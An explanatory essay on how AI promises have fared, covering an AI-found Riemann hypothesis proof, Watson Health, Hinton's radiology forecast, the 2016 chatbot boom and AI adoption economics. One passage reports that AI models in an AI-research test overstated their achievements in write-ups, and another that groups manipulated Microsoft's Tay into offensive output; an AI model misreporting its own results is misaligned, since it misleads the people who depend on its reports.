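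The proof is correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was closer to 60,000. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. One expert told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Some critics call the proof an "empty triumph" for this reason, but being hard to read did not make it any easier to find.

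None of the usual ways a surprise can mislead applies here. There was no solution to copy, and the statement matched its name. Selective memory doesn't explain the surprise either, because people had singled out this problem beforehand. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, wrote that it was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, stood to gain from the claim, but nobody had to take the company's word for it.

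Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt at the same problem, written without AI, became public that day. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

### "No closer to being solved"

In August an unreleased version of Claude had already attempted the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that it soon abandoned the attempt and worked on a related question, the share of zeros whose real part is one half. Mathematicians had proved that this share was at least 41.6 percent, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 percent after 650 failed ideas. The article said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

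The proof came about three months later. The article was not a failed prediction about AI, because it described the state of research and made no forecast. Its most discouraging line came from James Maynard of Oxford, who saw "no pathway" from "any of these approaches" to the full hypothesis. He meant the approaches in Claude's paper. Even a proof that 100 percent of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis would not have been enough, because among infinitely many zeros a few exceptions can make up zero percent. Alpöge's timeline starts from a different result, so Maynard may well have been right about them.

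The article was a good guide to how far the known methods reached, but it could have misled readers about when a proof would come, because that also depended on how quickly AI would find new methods. On 6 October OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. This is weaker than saying they equal one half, but in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it. Even then, few people expected a proof of the full hypothesis so soon. Forecasts on Metaculus had pointed to the 2040s in July, and just before Alpöge's announcement they still pointed to about 2035, though Mowshowitz allows that some of those forecasters had probably not updated their numbers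 for a while.

### Work that is harder to check

Lean suits AI unusually well because a checker can settle in minutes whether even an enormous proof is valid, so a model can fail hundreds of times and keep the one attempt that works. However, the check covers only the code, so the explanation that people read can be wrong even when the code is right. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not correspond to the written one.

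Most research has nothing like Lean. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The evidence so far on improving AI is less impressive. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

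This task was open-ended, but people could still test the answer by measuring how much a new method helped. That required paying for experiments, and the models had to decide what to try without quick feedback on each idea. Their write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. Lean would reject a proof that didn't establish its result, but here somebody had to compare the claims with the results.

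Two newer models came closer without fully solving the task. But they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores may partly reflect memory, a problem that also affected SWE-bench Verified.

The test is a good reason not to treat the Riemann proof as a measure of general research ability. It cannot show that AI is bad at open-ended research, because it covered only one task and a handful of models, and Alpöge was using a different version of Claude. The proof is very strong evidence about AI's ability to solve problems that can be stated exactly and checked easily and reliably. Much scientific work lacks both an exact statement and such a check, and someone first has to decide which question is worth asking.

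## Why did Watson Health and the replacement of radiologists fall short?

Medicine has nothing like a proof checker. A doctor treating a cancer patient may wait months to find out whether the treatment works, and never finds out what a different one would have done. Two of AI's best-known failed promises come from medicine. After 2011 IBM promised that its Watson system would help doctors choose treatments, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest, predicted that software would soon read medical images better than radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading them. The two cases, which critics often mention together, went wrong in different ways. IBM sold a product that gave bad advice. Image-reading software often does well in tests, yet American hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

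### Watson for Oncology

In February 2011 Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The day after the last broadcast, IBM and the speech recognition company Nuance announced that they would adapt it for medicine and expected the first products within 18 to 24 months. Watson was meant to read patients' records, along with more medical literature than any doctor could, and suggest diagnoses and treatments. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, later called health care the company's "moonshot".

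Watson answered Jeopardy! questions by searching a large store of text for possible answers, running many separate programs to score the evidence for each one, and combining the scores using weights it had learned from old questions. This worked partly because the show had produced thousands of questions with agreed answers. Cancer specialists often disagree about the best treatment, so IBM had no comparable answer key for medicine.

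IBM had doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York teach its main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, which treatments they would choose. A doctor elsewhere could enter a patient's details and get a list of treatments, sorted into recommended, worth considering and to be avoided. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), IBM said that the product covered 13 cancers, that 230 hospitals around the world used it, and that its advice drew on data from real patients.

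In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides that contradicted the last of these claims. Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented them in June and July 2017, according to Healthcare Dive. According to *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the slides blamed IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering for training the software on a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones, and on the recommendations of a few specialists.

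Using hypothetical patients made some sense, because old records reflect old treatments. But software that learns from a few specialists' choices can at best repeat what those specialists would have recommended. That might still help a hospital with no cancer specialist, but it falls far short of finding the best treatment in the medical literature.

IBM's own medical specialists and its customers found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson. Gizmodo describes one in which Watson suggested chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer who also seemed to have severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test case and not a real patient, and STAT reported no deaths from the software's advice. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM, in cruder terms,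 that the product was worthless, and said the hospital had bought it partly for marketing.

IBM did not deliver the product it promised. Hospitals could buy Watson for Oncology, but they couldn't rely on it. IBM had also never shown that Watson could choose cancer treatments, since winning a quiz is poor evidence of that ability. IBM's promises after 2011 easily meet the working definition of hype. Its claim about real patients was different because IBM could have checked how it had trained its own software, and if STAT's documents are right, the claim was false.

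### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. They began work in 2012 and announced the project in October 2013, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the system was meant to analyse the records of patients with leukaemia or lung cancer so that doctors could advise on their care and match them with clinical trials. MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016. It had cost $62.1 million, and the hospital had never brought the system into use.

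The University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, published an audit in January 2017. The audit found that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). DataBahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* quotes the audit's finding that the project had also bypassed the hospital's normal process for approving information technology. The project's leader, the scientist Lynda Chin, was married to the hospital's president.

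The auditors looked at contracts and payments and expressly gave no opinion on what the software could do, although people often cite their audit as proof that Watson did not work. IBM maintained that the research had succeeded and that the hospital could have gone on to use the system. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that nobody had updated the system to work with MD Anderson's new patient-record software, so doctors couldn't have used it on current patients however good its advice was.

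This was therefore a failure of deployment, and the evidence leaves open whether the technology was capable enough. A spokeswoman told Xconomy that the university was looking for partners for similar work and would not exclude earlier partners (*UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*).

### The sale, and what Watson says about deep learning

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. The companies did not disclose the price, but the press reported that it was more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health data and imaging companies for the business, so the business also fell short financially.

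When Watson won Jeopardy!, more than a year before the ImageNet result of 2012, it used machine learning to weigh evidence but did not use deep neural networks. IBM later added deep learning to some products sold under the Watson name. Watson for Oncology still depended on specialists to supply cases and preferred treatments, which makes it more like the expert systems of the 1980s than a network that learns from a million photographs.

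Watson's failure is therefore weak evidence about what neural networks can learn. It still belongs in a history of AI promises after 2012, and critics can fairly use it to show how a large company sold AI to hospitals. Some of the obstacles would have affected any technique, since a neural network can't read records in an unsupported format either. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* accuses deep learning researchers of declaring a problem solved once a program does well on a benchmark. IBM made much the same mistake with an older technique when it took success on a quiz as a sign that Watson could work in medicine.

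### Hinton's prediction

Hinton made his statement at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016. *Is the Singularity Near?*, a page on a medical imaging website, gives a fuller version than most reports. Hinton said people should stop training radiologists immediately because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added that it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

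The economist Joshua Gans was there and found the argument compelling at the time. He recalls that Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, who were on stage with Hinton, didn't push back either. Gans now separates Hinton's prediction that software would take over reading images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was about capability, which Hinton knew a great deal about. The advice also assumed that hospitals would use the software, that reading images was most of a radiologist's job, and that the number of scans would not grow much. Hinton had no special knowledge of any of these.

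Following the advice was also riskier than believing the prediction, because training a radiologist takes five or six years. About 2.5 percent of American radiologists left the workforce in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. At that rate, five years without any new radiologists would have shrunk the profession by about 12 percent. If the software had then been late, hospitals would have needed years to make up the loss.

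Training programmes ignored Hinton. The table shows what happened in the United States.

| | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists treating Medicare patients | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) |
| Average pay | $526,000 (2024) | $571,000 (2025) |
| Training places offered | 1,412 (2025) | 1,478 (2026) |

The number of radiologists comes from Imaging Technology News (2024). *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* estimates a slightly higher figure for 2023, at 37,482. The pay figures come from surveys by the medical website Medscape, reported in Radiology Business' *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology* and AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. The figures for training places come from RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* and cover diagnostic radiology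 and interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide procedures.

A shortage of radiologists can have causes unrelated to AI. The ACR reports that the share of radiologists leaving each year more than doubled between 2014 and 2022, and that imaging has grown faster than the number of radiologists. Some commentators also cite shortages of radiologic technologists, who take the images, although Hinton's prediction was about the doctors who read them. For example, Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, point out that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size should have.

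The prediction that the world would need fewer radiologists may itself have made them scarcer. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, fears that talk of replacement discourages medical students and could worsen the shortage. The number of applicants fell in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), though nobody has shown that fear of AI was the reason. Any effect on supply is small so far, since programmes filled 98 percent of their places for new doctors in diagnostic radiology (AuntMinnie, 2026).

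In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, and he now expected a combination of AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images. His clarification fits his 2016 claim that deep learning would "do better", which was about images, but it doesn't fit his advice to stop training radiologists, which would make sense only if software were going to replace them rather than help them.

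### What the software can do

A year after Hinton spoke, researchers released CheXNet, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Several companies have since produced models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests, and together these models cover hundreds of diseases.

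The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 products on its list of medical devices that use AI in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. About three-quarters are for radiology. RT Medical counted 1,164 radiology devices among the 1,524 listed by the end of March. These counts are weak evidence of quality, because the maker of a program that assists a doctor usually has to show the FDA only that the program matches products already on sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that of 691 devices, fewer than 2 percent cited a randomised trial.

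The best trials are encouraging, however. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) summarises a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that included 105,934 women. With the software's help, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, without more false alarms. The software helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each image, so the trial tested radiologists using AI rather than AI alone. In Germany, a study of 460,000 women at 12 centres also found more cancers with less work for radiologists, according to Femtech Insider.

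Most radiology models look for one finding in one type of image. A radiologist has to notice any abnormality, and general-purpose AI models, which accept any image, have been much worse at this than radiologists. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested five of these models on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83 percent right and trainees 45 percent, while the best model, GPT-5, got 30 percent. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* then reported 57 percent for a newer model from Google. Its lead over the trainees amounts to only about six of the 50 cases, but the improvement on GPT-5 is large.

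A harder version of the test has 200 cases and lets a model answer that it does not know. Many of the 16 models tested gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Software that presents every answer with full confidence, including the wrong ones, is much harder for a radiologist to use than software that sometimes reports uncertainty, because someone has to check every answer.

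Hinton's prediction about capability came partly true. Within ten years, deep learning could match or beat radiologists on many narrow tasks, but the published tests do not show it doing so across the full range of images. Hospitals do buy the products. The clearest failure was the promise about deployment, that software would read images in place of radiologists.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

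One reason is that models do worse outside their tests. Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals, which may use different scanners or record data differently. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested at just one hospital. Developers also tend to train models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image.

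Doctors also behave differently when they have software to rely on. In 1998 the FDA approved an early kind of program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid doctors $7 extra for using one. By 2010 radiologists used such programs on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But when researchers compared 43 clinics, those that had adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies and did not find more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read films with the software's prompts found about half of the cancers, while a group without prompts found 68 percent. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt showed no cancer.

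Those programs predate deep learning, so their error rates, like Watson's, are a poor guide to today's models. People's tendency to trust a machine too much could well persist, but the Swedish trial suggests that a better program, used more carefully, can outweigh this problem.

Interpreting images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took up just 36 percent of radiologists' time. They also supervised scans, discussed results with other doctors, taught, and checked whether colleagues had ordered the right scans. One reader of Mousa's article objected that the study covered only hospital staff, and that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. For them the share must be much higher.

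Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that AI programs that detect abnormalities can slow radiologists down by making them work out which detections are false.

Demand has also grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Growth like this could absorb the time that software saves. Suppose that reading takes 36 percent of a radiologist's time and software halves it, so that each scan needs 18 percent less time overall. If scans and other work both rise by 25 percent, radiologists' total workload becomes 1.25 × 0.82, or about 1.03 times what it was. If the software did all of the reading, the total would be 1.25 × 0.64, or 0.80, and hospitals would need a fifth less of radiologists' time.

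Reading scans faster can increase demand for them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 98 percent more productive on CT scans within a year. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa found no sign that hospitals laid off radiologists. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient increases the total amount people use. This explains the effect of digital images well, but AI can't yet have had a similar effect on the same scale. By one 2024 estimate, only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, and most of the recent growth in scans probably has more to do with an ageing population and wider insurance.

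Law and money also matter. Medicare and Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Many policies therefore exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, works without a doctor. Its maker got around this exclusion by covering the damages itself.

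These rules are partly a response to weaknesses in the software itself. The FDA asks more of programs that work alone because a hidden fault could hurt thousands of people before anyone noticed, and the drop in accuracy between hospitals shows this worry is reasonable. American payment rules also can't explain why hospitals in Europe still employ radiologists. The rules do, however, make radiology a poor guide to other occupations. Gans argues that because radiology looked so easy to automate, its survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere, but few other workers have a public insurer that will pay only if one of them signs the result.

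Both the software and the rules are changing. Aidoc, a radiology software company, used more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays to test a system that drafts whole reports (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). The company ran the study itself, and the system was still investigational at the end of November 2026.

In September 2026 European regulators certified a program from the Berlin company Vara to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that European screening programmes have every mammogram read twice, and that Vara says around 97 percent are normal. A program that handled only the clearest of these could still do much of the reading, and at least one radiologist would read each of the others.

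## Was the 2016 chatbot boom wrong, or early?

Hinton's prediction about radiology has partly come true, some of it late. Microsoft and Facebook were also partly right in 2016, when they announced that people would soon deal with businesses by writing to software. The excitement collapsed within two years, and the chatbot boom looked like a plainer failure than Hinton's prediction, but by 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT. The two companies were right that people would want to talk to software, but they expected it too soon and from the wrong technology. They also said conversation would replace apps, which has not happened.

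### "Bots are the new apps"

Facebook set off the boom in August 2015 by announcing M, an assistant inside its Messenger app that would make purchases, arrange travel and book restaurants. At the end of March 2016, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told developers that "bots are the new apps". The television station KSDK described a demonstration in which Microsoft's assistant, Cortana, helped someone plan a trip to Ireland and brought in a hotel chain's chatbot to book the room. Gizmodo reported that Nadella thought the shift to bots could matter as much as the graphical interface had on desktop computers.

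Two weeks later Mark Zuckerberg opened Messenger to other companies' bots. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said nobody likes calling a business or wants to install a new app for every service. He showed how a customer could order flowers by sending a message, and expected to spend five years building up the system. Microsoft wrote in *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) that it wanted bots to become the quickest way to shop and the easiest way to book a family holiday. More than 30,000 developers were already using its tools.

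Gartner, the consultancy behind the hype cycle, forecast that 80 percent of new business applications would use chatbots by 2020. It also predicted that by 2021 more than half of large organisations would spend more each year on bots than on mobile apps, and that by 2022 bots would power 85 percent of customer service interactions. Grudin (2023), who studies how people use computers, lists these forecasts in *ChatGPT and Chat History* and calls them "hopelessly exaggerated".

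### Scripts and intents

Many bots of the time followed a script. The developer drew up a decision tree, and each answer from the customer led to the next question. This was the fastest and easiest way to build a bot, according to Data Science Central.

More ambitious bots used an intent classifier, a program that sorts each sentence into one of a few categories, or intents, chosen by the developer. In an example from the software company SSW, "Who is working on SophieBot" and "Show me people working on SophieBot" count as the same intent. The program also picks out details such as a project's name, so the bot can look up the right record. The developer Tyreus welcomed this approach because developers could write replies for a handful of intents instead of thousands of possible sentences. But a bot built this way could do only what its developer had thought of.

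Suppose a customer asks a florist's bot to send tulips to his mother on Friday, or to his sister if his mother is still in hospital. The classifier recognises an order for flowers and finds "tulips" and "Friday", but cannot represent the condition. Torchbox's *Technology Landscape Review* (2019), a study of chatbots for British councils, listed conditional and multiple requests among the common limitations of these systems, along with the "long tail" of unusual questions.

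Facebook described its own version much more confidently. David Marcus (2016), who ran Messenger and is not the AI critic Gary Marcus, wrote in *Messenger Platform at F8* that Facebook's Bot Engine would help developers build bots that interpret what people mean and keep getting better. On stage he said that once a developer had supplied sample conversations, "it can handle any variation of that conversation on its own".

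### The collapse

In early 2017 the news site The Information reported that Messenger's bots, taken together, could fulfil only 30 percent of requests without a human stepping in. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* repeated the figure. Grudin instead writes that 70 percent of the bots reportedly could not answer simple questions. The 2017 version, which counts requests rather than bots, is probably closer to the original.

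Companies were already leaving Messenger. The clothing retailer Everlane, one of its first partners, went back to email, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*. Customers of the shopping service Spring found its bot hard to use, although David Marcus had chosen it to show on stage.

Facebook then gave bots a permanent menu and let developers switch off typing. In The Register's *Confirmed* (2017), Syd Lawrence, whose company sold tools for building bots, approved of the change, saying people preferred pressing buttons. "No one wants to talk to a chatbot," he said. That was a natural conclusion from the bots he had seen, but people were rejecting poor products rather than the idea of talking to a chatbot.

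M had a different problem, its reliance on human workers. Social Media Today reported that contractors oversaw every request. Facebook hoped to learn from the cases that needed a human and automate them, but Grudin writes that there were too many exceptions. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it was closing M, saying it had "learned a lot" (quoted in CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018)). According to ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant*, M reached only about 2,000 people in California but was popular with them. This suggests that people did want such an assistant, at least when humans did the hard parts.

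Microsoft's most notorious bot of the period, Tay, was designed to chat with people on social media, not to handle tasks such as bookings, and it reused words from their messages. Organised groups soon got it to write offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Its successor, Zo, had staff monitoring it around the clock and attracted over a million users. Microsoft closed Zo after two and a half years because it was expensive to run and nobody had found a way to make money from it.

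Better technology would not have saved every bot. Grudin recalls three that suited their tasks perfectly and worked well, "even brilliantly", but all three shut down. An airline retired its check-in assistant, which had the persona of a young woman, because people typed so much sexual abuse at it. The other two attracted too few customers.

### What came back in 2022

Bots had not been improving steadily towards something like ChatGPT, which surprised many AI researchers too. In April 2022, less than eight months before its release, Stack Overflow (2022) wrote that most chatbots relied on intent classification. Those bots matched each message to one of a list of intents, whereas ChatGPT uses a language model to compose a reply to whatever text it receives, so nobody has to foresee that the customer's mother might be in hospital. The reply may be wrong, but it can at least take such details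 into account.

In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), Boris Katz, a pioneer of virtual assistants at MIT, argued that then-current techniques would never make Siri or Alexa truly smart. He was right about the assistants people had at home at the time. But OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, a month earlier, so an early form of the technology that would do much better already existed.

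ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese news site DoNews, which cited Bloomberg. These are OpenAI's own figures, but an outside firm, Sensor Tower, estimated that the app had passed a billion monthly users by June (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). An OpenAI executive puts the number of search-like questions people ask ChatGPT at about a fifth of Google's queries (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026).

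The central promise of 2016, that ordinary people would use computers by talking to them, has therefore come true. OpenAI, which was four months old when Facebook opened Messenger to bots, benefited most. Microsoft benefited by investing in OpenAI from 2019 rather than through its bot tools. People use ChatGPT heavily for questions they might have put to a search engine, whereas the bots launched in 2016 were mostly for shopping, travel and customer service.

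Assistants that run errands are further behind. In August 2026 Facebook's parent company, Meta, launched a personal agent called Muse, which had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). That is roughly 5,000 times the number of people M ever reached, but people who open an account may not trust Muse with tasks such as booking a holiday.

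People still use apps. ChatGPT is one itself, and an average of 3.64 billion people a day used Meta's apps in the third quarter of 2026, 3 percent more than a year earlier. Zuckerberg and Nadella imagined a separate bot for each company, but the assistant that caught on was a single program that could discuss almost anything. That program arguably does partly solve a problem Zuckerberg complained about, needing a new app for every service.

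Even for booking travel, the many specialised bots may have been unnecessary. *The AI Illusion* (Pieraccini, 2026) describes experiments in which one language model with the right tools searched for flights and hotels and planned a trip within a budget. It did as well as teams of specialised AI agents given equal computing power. Pieraccini has not yet published the details, and planning a trip in a test is easier than handling real customers' money.

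### False, late, or kept by other means

David Marcus's statement that the Bot Engine could handle any variation of a conversation was false. He was describing a tool that developers could use that afternoon, so later inventions can't make his statement true. Gartner's forecasts also failed, because they gave dates and had not come true by then.

Driverless taxis are a better example of a promise that came true late. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million of them on the road in 2020, and General Motors had planned to start its own service in 2019. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a service with no one at the wheel to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. In 2026 it carries paying passengers in several American cities. The technology worked roughly when the optimists said it would, but wide deployment came years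 later. Waymo reached that point by improving its existing combination of sensors, detailed maps and machine learning.

The chatbots promised in 2016 also arrived late, but improving the bots of that time would not have produced them. Speech recognition has a similar history. Pieraccini, who worked on it for decades, recalls that in the 1990s he and his colleagues thought natural spoken dialogue was "a few years away" and then said so every year. In 2005 Matthew Paul Thomas collected Bill Gates's public predictions since 1997 of when speech recognition would be mainstream. Gates had variously said by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. Pieraccini thinks meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology".

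Gates deserves little credit for his date of 2010, because he named six different years. That date was about right on a loose reading of "mainstream", since Apple's Siri brought voice commands to ordinary phones in 2011. Nadella took even less risk, since he spoke only of "the years to come" and gave no date by which his prediction could fail.

### Who deserves credit for a promise kept by other means?

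The case for giving Facebook and Microsoft credit is that people who foresee a use for a technology rarely know how engineers will make it possible, so requiring them to name the method would rule out almost all such forecasts. Nadella spoke of "human language" and "advanced machine intelligence" in general terms, and language models fit that description.

This standard is far too generous because it allows any method and sets no deadline, so everyone who promises something physically possible eventually gets credit. The boom also seems to have contributed little to the later success. OpenAI trained its models on huge amounts of writing, not on the scripts and intents that thousands of developers had written for Messenger.

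The promise combined a claim about demand with a claim about capability. Facebook had decent evidence of demand, since people were already sending businesses a billion messages a month through Messenger. Most of those messages went to human staff, but they showed that customers were willing to write instead of calling. Facebook deserves credit for this, and more than Lawrence does. It had no comparable evidence that its software could answer the messages. M still depended on human trainers, as David Marcus acknowledged in the same speech in which he praised the Bot Engine. By the working definition of hype, Facebook hyped what bots could do at the launch, though it guessed fairly well what people wanted.

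The promise was also made to developers, who were told to start building that day. A developer who believed it and spent 2016 writing intents for a shopping bot gained nothing from being right about what chatbots would be able to do in 2026.

### What lateness costs investors

A fund that put $1 million into a bot company in 2016 and wanted a return of 20 percent a year would need its stake to be worth about $2.5 million if the company succeeded after five years, or about $6.2 million if success took ten. The company would also have to pay wages for another five years. Few start-ups could have waited that long. Ethan Bloch had redirected his successful company, Digit, to focus on bots, and by January 2018 he was telling *Inc.* magazine that he didn't know if chatbots "were ever alive".

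A venture can fail by being early even when it has chosen the right technology. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its driverless taxi company, Cruise, and stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, when Waymo was already carrying passengers in several cities. But Cruise's engineers had been working on the right problem, and GM could move some of their work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. Much less of the early work can be reused when a different technology succeeds. A decision tree written for a 2016 pizza-ordering chatbot is of little use in a chatbot built on a language model.

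Grudin compares the boom to a gold rush, in which shopkeepers did better than most miners. Companies that sold tools for building bots may have made more money than those that built the bots. Hugging Face, one of the start-ups that did well, began with a chatbot that tried to detect its users' emotions. Its early investors backed it for that product, but it eventually dropped the bot and moved into tools for other people's machine learning.

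## Have use and profit kept pace with what AI can do?

Radiologists kept their jobs after software could read many kinds of scan. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of overconfident deep learning researchers, expect the same in much of the economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, gives their reasons. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, meaning that it may transform the economy, but over decades.

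This claim is about deployment and returns, so it is compatible with very fast progress in capability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that people who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood that view. By the same reasoning, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute their view. Evidence against it would have to show that AI's use and economic effects are catching up with its abilities.

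### How a gain in ability gets held up

The argument separates three stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can move: invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). In an example from Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review each other's work, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

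The delay starts within a single job, because AI may speed up only some of the steps. Imagine a company that takes ten weeks to release a software update: four to write the code, and six to decide what to build, review the code and test it with customers. If AI makes writing the code four times as fast, an update takes seven weeks, so the company can release 43 percent more updates. If AI wrote the code instantly, an update would still take six weeks. The company could then release at most 67 percent more updates, and a model that was better only at writing code would not raise that limit.

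Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts the same effect in the company's own laboratories, where the tasks AI is worst at will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

The company in the example could get round its bottleneck by hiring reviewers or letting customers test earlier versions, but then it has to change people's jobs and decide who is responsible for mistakes. This can take much longer than buying software. Factories likewise gained little from electricity while their owners only replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, from buildings laid out around many small motors.

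Slow adoption makes sense where mistakes are dangerous. The medical records company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it at one American hospital system and found that it missed about two-thirds of cases.

None of these delays has a fixed length. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. But they object to treating a bottleneck as the end of the discussion. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, and clinical trials will still take years. They then ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could shorten the testing. This is a sensible amendment, but it makes the original forecast of "decades" harder to pin down, since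 the delay now depends on how hard people work to reduce it.

### More code than software

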